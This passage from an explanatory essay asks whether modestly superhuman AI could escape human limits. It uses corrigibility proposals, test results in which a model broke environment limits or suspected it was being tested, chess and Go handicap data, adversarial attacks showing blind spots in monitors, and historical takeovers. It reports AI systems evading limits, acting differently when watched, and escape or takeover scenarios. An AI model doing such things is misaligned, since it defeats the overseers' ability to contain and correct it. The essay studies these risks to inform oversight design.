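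*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a system of this kind is guaranteed to obey a shutdown request. Among other things, the human must never ask for shutdown when it isn't needed, and the system must know everything the human has observed. These conditions are hard to meet with ordinary staff, who sometimes panic and often know things they haven't written down.

Carey's problem doesn't depend on how capable the system is compared with its programmers. A much less capable system would ignore them for the same reason, although they could stop it more easily.

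### Accepting correction whoever is right

Other designs try to make a system accept correction without first judging whether the humans are right. Soares and colleagues set out four requirements, which Carey summarises. The system should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, no incentive to prevent this, and no incentive to press the button itself. Any systems it creates should also obey shutdown commands.

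*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three approaches, including indifference and the uncertainty in the off-switch game. Under indifference, developers give the system exactly as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. A robot that expects a reward of 9 for continuing then also gets 9 for shutting down, so its incentives no longer depend on the quality of human judgement.

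However, a tiny gain can break the tie. In one of Carey's examples, the system gets slightly more reward by avoiding the situation where people could press the button, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else. Developers could adjust the reward to cancel this gain too, but the system would then have no reason to choose one option over the other. If they told it to let humans break every tie, it would defer to them on every decision that affected the chance of shutdown and lose most of its autonomy. A large bonus for shutting down doesn't work either, because even a system that works properly would switch itself off to collect it.

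The third approach is ignorance, which means building a system that behaves as if shutdown will never happen. Such a system has no reason to plan against shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the off switch working and might damage it while doing something else.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training systems to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, while still preferring good work to bad when the shutdown time is the same. Such a system would resemble an employee who works hard but wouldn't give up anything to change the date the contract ends. Thornley distinguishes this lack of preference from indifference. If someone adds a small reward to one of two options, an indifferent system will choose that option, while a system that lacks a preference may still lack one. The proposal therefore addresses the weakness Carey found, and it doesn't require humans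 to judge well. Developers would still have to train the trait into a capable system and make sure it lasted in new situations.

A system that accepts correction regardless of who is right will also accept it from people who are wrong. A careless manager could shut it down during an emergency, and a thief who got hold of the controls could retrain it. Safety would then depend heavily on who was allowed to order a shutdown or retraining.

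### How present systems behave in tests

Developers can't read a model's aims directly, so they rely partly on tests of whether it stays within limits when it has a chance to break them. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 used access from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

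The second finding weakens the first, because a system that accepts its limits and a system that behaves well only during tests can get almost the same score. Suppose one model breaks limits 3% of the time, whether or not it suspects a test. Another does so 3% of the time when it suspects a test and 39% of the time when it doesn't. If the second model suspects a test in 96% of test cases, it will break limits in about 4.4% of them. That is close to the first model's 3%, although the second model would be far more dangerous in ordinary use.

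Mythos 5.2 isn't necessarily like the second model. It may suspect that it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, and the two findings come from different sets of tests. The improvement over Mythos 5 is still good evidence of how the newer model behaves when it may be under observation. But Anthropic says the model's suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Testers could look only at cases in which the model doesn't mention a test, but few would remain. If the model mentioned a test in 96% of 1,000 scenarios, only 40 would be left, and a model that breaks limits 3% of the time would be expected to do so in about one of them. A model might also suspect a test without mentioning it. More capable models will probably get better at recognising tests, so good results may become less informative as systems move further beyond human ability. Records of ordinary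 use partly avoid this problem, but ordinary work may rarely give a system an opportunity to break a limit that is worth taking.

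## What a small edge wins in games

Games make it easy to measure how much a small lead in ability helps. The rules are fixed, both sides want to win, and there are records of millions of results. In chess, the stronger side can also start with fewer pieces, so people can test how large an advantage in resources makes up for a gap in skill. Russell's comparison of the world to a larger chessboard leaves out unequal resources, because both sides in ordinary chess start with the same pieces.

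### What a rating gap predicts

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has the rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only the gap matters, so the prediction is the same for two beginners 100 points apart as for two grandmasters.

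A player rated 100 points higher therefore still loses more than a third of the game points. The advantage is clearer over a long match, where that player wins about 83% of the time if the match has eleven games and none end in draws.

*The New Chess World Champion*, an essay on computer chess, describes how the writer László Mérő compared games by counting the steps of about 200 rating points between a typical adult beginner and the world champion. Chess has about 11 steps, shogi (Japanese chess) 14 and Go 25, while noughts and crosses may have only one. An AI one step above a champion rated 2800 would have the same advantage over the champion that the champion has over a strong grandmaster rated 2600. The grandmaster still scores about a quarter of the points in their games.

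Faster thinking helps surprisingly little by this measure. The essay puts the gain from doubling a chess program's speed at about 30 points, down from 50 a decade earlier. A 30-point lead gives an expected score of 54%. Vinge's imaginary prisoner thinks a million times faster than the guards, which is about 20 doublings. At 30 points each, they would add up to a 600-point lead and an expected score of 97%.

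### Where extra ability stops paying

A system that is slightly better than people in general may not be slightly better at the task that matters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose a simple curve that relates the two. Let g be a player's general ability and E(g) the player's Elo rating at one particular game. Then

E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁,

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂,

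E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂.

Below the threshold g₁, extra ability has no effect because the player can't play the game at all. A toddler who is bright for their age loses at chess just as often as any other toddler. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points at the game. Above g₂, the task is saturated, so more ability no longer improves the result. A player reaches this point in noughts and crosses after learning the basic strategy.

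In the middle range, the slope α determines how much a small edge in general ability raises the expected score. If a system leads by 100 points in general ability and α is 0.5, it leads by 50 points at the game and can expect to score 57%. If α is 2, it leads by 200 points and can expect 76%.

Engels and colleagues tested the curve on a game called Counting-to-21. Two players take turns raising a count by 1 to 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then landing on 6, 11 and 16. If the opponent adds 3, for example, the first player adds 2. Once both players know this method, the result depends only on who goes first.

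The researchers explained the rules to various language models, asked each to write a program that plays the game, and ran the programs against each other. They measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The results roughly followed the curve: they were flat among the weakest models, then rose, then flattened again once the models had found the winning method. The weaker models fitted the curve less well, possibly because Arena ratings partly measure which answers people like. The researchers also chose the straight line in the middle as a simplification, so the test doesn't rule out sudden jumps in other tasks.

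Chess is far from solved, but draws have a similar effect at the top level. In the computer championship final that the essay describes, two of the best programs played 64 games and drew 53. If a human rated 2800 draws one game in fifty against a program and loses the rest, the program's rating can't exceed about 3600, because it scores only 99% against that human.

Limits on AI systems probably differ, as games do, in how much a small edge in skill helps. A bank clerk who must refuse any payment without two signatures can follow that rule as well as a genius could. An engineer who has to decide whether ten thousand lines of unfamiliar code are safe has a task more like chess. Designers can try to make the overseer's task as much like the clerk's as possible. Engels and colleagues also estimated the slope in four simplified oversight games, but it is still uncertain for real oversight.

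### A pawn for 200 points

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the chess programs Rybka and Komodo, estimated in 1999 that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. He took nearly 300,000 games between players rated at least 2300, selected positions where one side had more material for at least three moves, and compared the players' results with their ratings.

Kaufman's 200-point figure assumes that players who were a pawn down had, on average, got back half of its value, because players sometimes give up a pawn on purpose for an attack or better-placed pieces. If they had got nothing back, the same results would imply only about 100 points. He also checked the estimate against the value of a move. Moving first is worth about 40 points in master play, so a full extra move is worth about 80. Players usually value a pawn at two or three moves, and two and a half moves come to 200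 points.

By the traditional count, each side starts with 39 points of material: a queen (9), two rooks (5 each), two bishops and two knights (3 each) and eight pawns (1 each). A player with a 200-point rating lead would normally score 76%, but can expect only an even result after giving up one pawn, which is less than 3% of their material. A player with a 100-point lead who gives up a pawn can expect about 36%. If conflicts between people and AI were at all like chess, people would need only a modest advantage to cancel an AI's small edge in ability.

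They would also have to know how to use it. Kaufman thought material was worth less than this among weaker players and more among grandmasters. In a later comment, he estimated that an extra knight was worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a club player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by accident. Similarly, an off switch is worth more to a team that has practised using it than to one that has to look up how it works.

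### Beating Stockfish without its queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tried much larger handicaps. The blogger, with an estimated rating of about 1100, played Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549. The formula gives the blogger about one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten.

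The method was to avoid terrible mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. At the start, titotal had 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides then exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count would be 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

Smaller handicaps helped much less. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, titotal won about half the games. When it started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more games to win one. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the missing material. An advantage may be worth very little if people can't use it in time; a company's lawyers, for instance, couldn't help during an escape that takes ten minutes.

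titotal was answering the argument that people can't expect to beat a superior opponent, so there is no point in asking how they would lose. The nine wins refute the general form of that argument. They don't tell us what the equivalent of a queen would be in a conflict with an AI system, as titotal acknowledges.

### Programs trained to play from behind

Readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Its developers had built it to find the best move against an equally strong player, from positions that arise in normal games. It had not been trained to play from a queen down, or to set traps that a person might miss but a strong program would detect.

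Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess project, has since produced programs that specialise in this. Their developers trained them using a model of human play, and they are much better at exploiting human mistakes. They also avoid even exchanges, which were the basis of titotal's method. As Kaufman explained in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4.

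Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, played three fast matches against these programs. He drew when the program started without its queen, lost 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook, and lost 14 to 2 when it started without a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a person now needs nearly the strength of an international master, roughly 2400, to break even in fast games when the program has no queen. titotal, rated 1100, did far better than break even against Stockfish without its queen. Fast games favour the program, so the comparison isn't exact, but the missing queen plainly helped the human less once developers trained a program to play without it.

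Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports the results of a $300 prize that the project offered in March 2026 for beating a chess program. The program started each game without its queen, and the human started without a knight. To win the prize, a titled player had to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. At first each side had three minutes for the whole game, and the program scored over 86%. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games under the longer limit, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14. He had lost more games than he won on his first day of trying. The next best player scored 25 to 32.

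People do much better against the program when they have time to think. In Jerusalem in November 2025, human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while the program moved at its usual fast pace in up to twelve games at once. In the 31 games it started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so it performed at about the level of a player rated 2321. In fast games with the same handicap, it had performed at about 2909 against players from the world's top 50.

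By this comparison, long thinking time was worth nearly 600 rating points to the humans, or about three pawns at Kaufman's old rate. The true figure may be lower, because many of the players in Jerusalem were young and probably stronger than their ratings. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, a forum discussion, Kaufman suggested that the knight handicap would be about fair for Nakamura at ten minutes plus five seconds per move. Nakamura had lost heavily at three minutes plus two seconds. This gives people who oversee AI systems a good reason to slow down any important action.

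Even with plenty of time, the humans in Jerusalem had to play extremely well to win. Nobody won with less than 97% accuracy, a measure of how closely a player's moves match the ones Stockfish rates best. Some players drew with 94%, and others lost with over 90%. The program kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something.

These figures are about winning, but people who guard an AI system mostly need to avoid losing. The humans in Jerusalem avoided losing in 13 of the 31 games. An amateur in Kaufman's forum thread drew five of 14 fast games against the program that starts without a rook. In the drawn games he posted, he blocked the position with pawns and moved the same pieces back and forth. This worked partly because the program tends to accept a draw by repetition when it is still behind. But a determined opponent might keep looking for a way through.

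### How far to trust the odds games

Jeremy Gillen collected records of many more games for *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, but he thinks they make the program look better than it is. People who start winning regularly tend to stop playing or choose a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing often stay to try again. The program also moves quickly, and many people copy its pace even when they have plenty of time. One user played more than a thousand games, enough to distort the results for a whole rating band.

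Prize challenges can have the opposite bias. The March challenge ended when somebody won, after many strong players had tried and failed. Xiong's 20 to 14 was therefore the best result among many attempts, and a typical grandmaster would do worse.

The programs could also still improve. Gillen suggests that a program could study an opponent's past games and aim for the mistakes that person makes. An AI system that had worked with the same engineers for a year might have plenty of material for doing something similar to them.

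Gillen recommends that anyone who assumes a structural advantage always beats intelligence play against these programs. But he doesn't treat the games as evidence that people would fail to contain an AI near human level. He mostly agrees with AI control researchers about whether such a system could escape. He doubts whether people could get trustworthy research out of it and whether they would stop training in time.

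The games suggest caution in testing limits, because a limit that stops a capable system which has never practised getting past it may not stop an equally capable system that has. Titotal's games alone would make even the strongest program seem easy to beat without its queen, but the program in those games wasn't playing to exploit a human opponent from a bad position.

### Strong Go programs that lose to weak ones

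A single rating for each player implies that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception. The researchers trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their best program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a setting well above human level, yet it loses to human amateurs. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

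The attacking program doesn't play good Go, but it wins by leading KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and capturing the whole ring before KataGo defends it. KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it examined ten million positions before each move. Human experts have learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Wang and colleagues gave the attacker two important advantages. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses, and it could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. An AI system's owners can have both advantages, since they can copy the system, freeze it and test it as often as they like. A weaker side can therefore find serious faults in a stronger one with enough practice.

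This also makes it riskier to use an AI system as an overseer. A monitoring program could be better than any human on average and still have a blind spot that lets a much weaker system get past the limit. The weaker system would need a way to practise, such as access to a copy of the monitor.

Repairs have only partly helped. The first attack Wang and colleagues found tricked KataGo, when it was playing without looking ahead, into ending the game too early. They blocked that trick, trained a new attacker, and discovered the attack with the ring of stones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three broader defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

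KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The improved KataGo defended well against the original attacker. But a newly trained attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with a different trick, which got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Another attacker used a larger ring to win 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

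Tseng and colleagues built their own defence over nine rounds, in each of which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The final version rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender examined 4,096. A different attacker, which had used 26% of the defender's computing power, still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move.

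They also built a Go program with another kind of neural network, to check whether the weakness came from KataGo's design. It lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a design mixing both kinds of network cut the average chance of falling to the ring attack from about 70% to 24%. However, this figure is for an existing attacker, and Tseng and colleagues had found that defences that stopped existing attackers failed against new ones.

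Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any one fixed attack took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. But a defence also has to cover attacks nobody has found yet. They suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning. Engineers could update the limits on an AI system in this way if they noticed its failed attempts to get past them.

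### What a board leaves out

Unlike chess players, people can change the rules partway through by adding a second lock, cutting an AI system's access or switching it off. The system isn't confined to a list of legal moves either.

Outside help could matter more than skill. The March challenge banned help from other chess programs. If it had been allowed, even a weak player could have copied Stockfish's moves and would presumably have won almost every game. People who oversee an AI system can get help from other AI systems, provided those systems can be trusted.

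A system might also win over people or machines that started on the other side, which can't happen in chess. Shogi comes closer, because captured pieces join the player who took them. A player with extra pieces therefore can't just trade until the opponent has nothing left, as titotal did in chess, so a large head start is worth less. *The New Chess World Champion* describes a shogi game in which its author, a chess master, had an extra rook and bishop, the largest advantage of its kind, and still lost easily to Kaufman. Kaufman told him that the world shogi champion could probably give Kaufman the same advantage and win.

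Both chess players can also see the whole board and know that a game is in progress, whereas an AI system's overseers might not know that it was working against them. titotal thinks secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side, but expects people to have an enormous advantage in resources if they discover a hostile AI early. A reader replied that discovering it would itself be a contest of intelligence. Hidden information can also help the overseers, because a system that can't tell which accounts are traps or which messages someone is reading has to take a risk whenever it acts.

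Finally, chess players start over after every game and a tournament counts all the results, but a single escape by an AI system might be permanent. A player rated 400 points below the opponent wins only 9% of games if none are drawn, but has a 61% chance of winning at least one out of ten. As in the earlier formula for repeated attempts, much depends on whether people shut a system down after a failed escape attempt.

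## What greater ability has won among people and states

The history of people competing for offices, money or territory is a less precise guide than game records, but it more closely resembles the situation of an AI system and its overseers. The gaps in ability it covers range from the modest one between a mayor and an average voter to the enormous one between humans and chimpanzees.

### Who gets the top jobs

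The Swedish army tested about nine in ten men born between 1951 and 1980, when they were 18 or 19. A written test of general intelligence gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9. Psychologists then interviewed those who scored at least 5 and graded their leadership potential based on traits such as persistence and emotional stability. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched the scores to the jobs the men held in 2011. Barak and Edelman relied on Swedish data of this kind when they noted that doctors outscore company heads.

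The average man had a cognitive score of 5.1, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.9.

| Group | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more staff | 6.7 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
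| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |

Authority does not simply follow intellect. In Sweden, the heads of large firms have lower cognitive scores than doctors, yet they earn three times as much and give orders to far more people. Mayors score lower still, although municipalities employ a fifth of the country's workforce.

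Ability still helps people win office. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the gap in ability scores between elected politicians and their siblings is 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so family background explains only part of the politicians' advantage. They also found that parties tend to put abler candidates higher on their lists.

A rough calculation shows what a small edge is worth. Suppose the scores of large-firm heads follow a normal curve with the same spread as everyone else's, but with a mean 0.84 standard deviations higher. A man x standard deviations above average is then

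exp(0.84x − 0.84²/2)

times as likely as a randomly chosen man to head a large firm. At x = 3, he is about 8.7 times as likely. If one man in a thousand gets such a job, his chance is still below 1%. An extra tenth of a standard deviation raises anyone's chance by about 9%, which is worth having but hardly amounts to taking over the business world.

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used similar army data on 1.3 million men and found that the median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability and the top 0.1% for income. Cognitive ability, personality and height together explained only about a tenth of the extra pay. For every large-company head, more than a hundred men in other management jobs had a better combination of these traits than the median head but did not get such a job during the seven-year study. Adams and colleagues conclude that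 the traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient.

Researchers disagree about the link between ability and pay among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,387 Swedish men. According to Fortune (2023), they found that ability stopped rising with pay above about 600,000 kronor a year, and that the top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, looked for the same plateau in comparable Finnish data and found instead that the link became steeper near the top. Even in Finland, the average man in the top 1% of earners was only at the 80th percentile for cognitive ability. Terviö could not explain the difference between the two countries.

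American figures suggest stricter selection. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* estimates that about half of American leaders are in the top 1% for ability, based on their having attended universities whose average test scores fall in that range. Only 20.6% of members of the House of Representatives attended such a university. But elite universities also provide useful contacts, and admission is weaker evidence of ability than a test score. Using actual test scores, Adams and colleagues found that only 17% of large-firm heads were in even the top 4%.

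All these comparisons measure an advantage over average people. The Swedish scale can't measure an advantage over the best humans, because its highest score covers the top 4% of men and doesn't distinguish a bright engineer from someone like John von Neumann.

### Exceptionally able children

Studies of gifted children cover people closer to the extreme of ability. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports on 1,650 people who were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. These rates are far above normal, but about nine in ten had none of these positions. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that 12% of a group of gifted children achieved eminence, under a broader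 definition that included judges and award-winning journalists.

In *When lightning strikes twice*, Makel et al. (2016) followed 259 children with IQs of at least 160, a level about one person in 30,000 reaches. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 9% held patents, and many were senior leaders in major organisations. But only 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university, almost the same share as in the much less selective group. The comparison is loose, since the groups differed in age and faced different job markets, but it gives no sign that the large difference in ability led to a large difference in academic rank.

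Interests and persistence may make up for considerably lower raw ability. In *Composing Meaningful Lives*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2023) compared people who had been in the top 0.01% in ability as children with people who had been top doctoral students in science and engineering. At 50, the two groups had similarly impressive careers.

Most of these people probably never tried to gain power. Science Norway suggests that many of the cleverest workers may look at a chief executive's job and decide that the pressure isn't worth the money. The low rates therefore understate what an exceptionally able person could win by pursuing only power, as a misaligned AI might. But such a person would still have to compete with other able people who wanted the same positions. Gifted children also can't copy themselves, as an AI system might, so the studies are better evidence about one slightly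 superhuman system than about a company with thousands of them.

### Humans and other apes

Russell's comparison with gorillas seems to favour the opposite conclusion, because humans gained power over every other ape, and their greater intelligence surely helped. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that individual intellect gets too much credit. On his account, humans pulled ahead because they learned so well from one another that, over many generations, they could build up more tools and techniques than anyone could have invented alone.

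In a 2007 experiment that Henrich discusses, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better at copying a solution someone had shown them. Henrich also describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a local plant, without fully preparing it the way local people did. Their companion John King survived because Aboriginal people took him in.

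Individual ability still mattered in these examples, because human culture required human brains. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and toddlers grow into adults who can solve problems that no chimpanzee can. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by human culture, never learned to talk.

A simple model shows how a small individual difference and a large cultural one could go together. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction f of what its parents knew and adds a new discoveries. Knowledge then levels off at K, where

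K = fK + a, which gives K = a/(1 − f).

The group ends up with 10a if f is 0.90 and 100a if f is 0.99, so learners who are only 10% better at keeping what they were taught eventually know ten times as much. But this takes a long time. If both groups start with nothing, the better learners are less than 50% ahead after ten generations.

Human history shows a similar delay. People with roughly modern bodies have existed for about 300,000 years but have farmed for only the last 12,000 or so. For most of that time, humans were cleverer than gorillas but had no control over the gorillas' future.

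If individual intellect was decisive, a slightly more capable AI might cross another threshold and gain abilities people lack. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists just above the human level, and the comparison with apes can't settle the question because the gap between apes and humans is so large. If culture was decisive, an AI system's position is quite different from that of the first humans, because it learns from human writing, which people can still read. Chimpanzees had no access to what humans knew, whereas a company's engineers start with much the same written knowledge as the system they oversee and can use other AI to search it.

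This protection would disappear if AI systems built up knowledge among themselves that people couldn't follow. Copies of a system can pass on files without losing anything, so f could be close to 1, and a "generation" might last a day. Henrich's reading therefore suggests less danger from one isolated system and more from a large population of systems with a shared memory. It also gives engineers a reason to limit what copies can pass to one another.

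### Small groups that conquered large societies

Some groups have gained power much faster. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo describes three conquests by small European forces. He thinks their technology and strategy were only moderately better than their opponents'.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He entered its capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. After the city drove him out, he returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers. He promised the Inca emperor a peaceful meeting, ambushed him, and gave orders through him for months. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand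 soldiers when he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, and in several battles his opponents had more guns.

Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He guesses that they would have lacked the skill at strategy and diplomacy that the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. The Europeans knew which promises they could break and whom they could turn against whom. He concludes that an AI might take over with a similarly modest advantage.

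A reader objected that the Spanish won mainly because of disease, citing Jared Diamond, Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann. Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro, killed the emperor and set off a civil war between two of his sons. It also struck the Aztec army between Cortés's retreat and his return. The reader added that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans had immunity to these diseases. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), gives most weight to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons, and much less to the brilliance of a few men.

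Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might require a time of chaos. He withdrew that concession after reading three long history books, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion hadn't changed. Kokotajlo's best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso also attempted much less and conquered the least. He wanted ports rather than empires, and he failed to take Aden, which guarded the route to the Red Sea.

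Kokotajlo denies having picked three lucky winners, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. Smaller expeditions did fail, though. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived.

Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army that took the Aztec capital. Most of the others were local allies who fought the Aztecs for their own reasons and later came under Spanish rule. An AI system with little power might likewise offer to help one side in a human conflict, and Kokotajlo imagines human factions with AI advisers rather than a war between humans and robots. Pizarro could paralyse an empire by seizing one man. A company that requires approval from several people in different places is harder to capture this way.

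The analogy is weaker when applied to limits on an AI, because the Aztecs hadn't built Cortés, couldn't read his letters and couldn't switch him off. The governor of Cuba was the one supposed to control him. He sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and persuaded the survivors to join him.

### Subordinates who took power and some who didn't

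Rulers have often depended on subordinates who could have overthrown them. The Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea and had them trained as soldiers, called Mamluks. They had no family or land in Egypt, so he expected them to depend on him completely, and they served him loyally. After al-Salih died in 1249, his son Turanshah began to give the Mamluks' positions to his own followers, and in 1250 they killed Turanshah. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

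Something like a trained-in rule failed here. The soldiers' training had made them loyal to one master under one set of conditions, and that loyalty didn't extend to his heir, Turanshah, who wanted to replace them. They had weapons, trust in each other, and a strong reason to act before he finished replacing them, so they didn't need an advantage in intelligence.

The Frankish kings lost power more slowly. They left so much of the government to their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, that in 751 the mayor Pepin could depose the last king of the dynasty with the pope's approval. AI Impacts describes a similar danger, in which people hand over one decision after another to a competent adviser.

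Other able subordinates kept to their limits. When the Byzantine general Belisarius was besieging Ravenna in 540, the Goths offered to make him emperor in the west. He pretended to accept, entered the city, and claimed it for his emperor, Justinian. He had an army and an invitation, so he turned down the throne mainly because he didn't want it, or didn't want it enough.

Otto von Bismarck had unified Germany and outmanoeuvred most of the statesmen in Europe, but he resigned as chancellor in 1890 when the 31-year-old emperor William II demanded it. Bismarck might have liked to keep power, but the constitution let the emperor dismiss him, and the army and the civil service would have obeyed the emperor. William was a far weaker politician, but he could remove Bismarck because Bismarck had no force of his own and the state could carry on without him, though perhaps less well.

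Bismarck lost in Germany despite being the abler man, while the Mamluks won in Egypt with no obvious intellectual advantage. The difference lay mainly in who commanded the armed men and what the subordinates wanted. Such stories can't show how often limits on able subordinates fail, because chroniclers write more about murdered sultans than about capable ministers who retire. They do suggest that an AI system is easier to remove if other people still control the machinery it uses and can run it without its help, as was true of Bismarck but not of the Mamluks.

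### A lead in AI against nuclear weapons

Governments that race to build AI often hope to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or fear that a rival will. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the view behind this race the "dominance doctrine". According to the doctrine, AI takes over AI research, so the leading country improves faster and its lead grows. That country uses the resulting systems to design and build new weapons, and eventually it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. The paper quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who compares a nation that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors.

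The margin between one country's AI and another's depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, they are eight times as capable. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive during a rapid acceleration.

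The leader would still have to deal with nuclear weapons. A country that can fire back can deter an attack, even if it would lose the war. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome this deterrent. He suggests that better sensors could improve missile defence and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that AI might locate the submarines and launchers that a country relies on to retaliate.

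A small improvement in stopping warheads would not be enough to prevent nuclear retaliation. Suppose a country has 100 warheads ready to retaliate, and an attacker has a 95% chance of stopping each one. The attacker should expect five to get through, and has only a 0.6% chance of stopping them all. Raising the 95% to 96% increases that chance to just 1.7%. To have a 90% chance of losing no cities, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead. Like the engineers who tried to close every route out of a computer, the attacker fails if it misses even one. But the calculation assumes that the warheads succeed or fail independently. A cyberattack that disabled the whole command system could stop all of them at once, and superior software skill might matter far more there than in missile defence.

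Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that AI would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it both brought a very rapid leap in military power and undermined nuclear retaliation. If the gains were gradual, other states could keep up by building their own systems. If they saw that a rival was about to become dominant, they could threaten it or attack its data centres.

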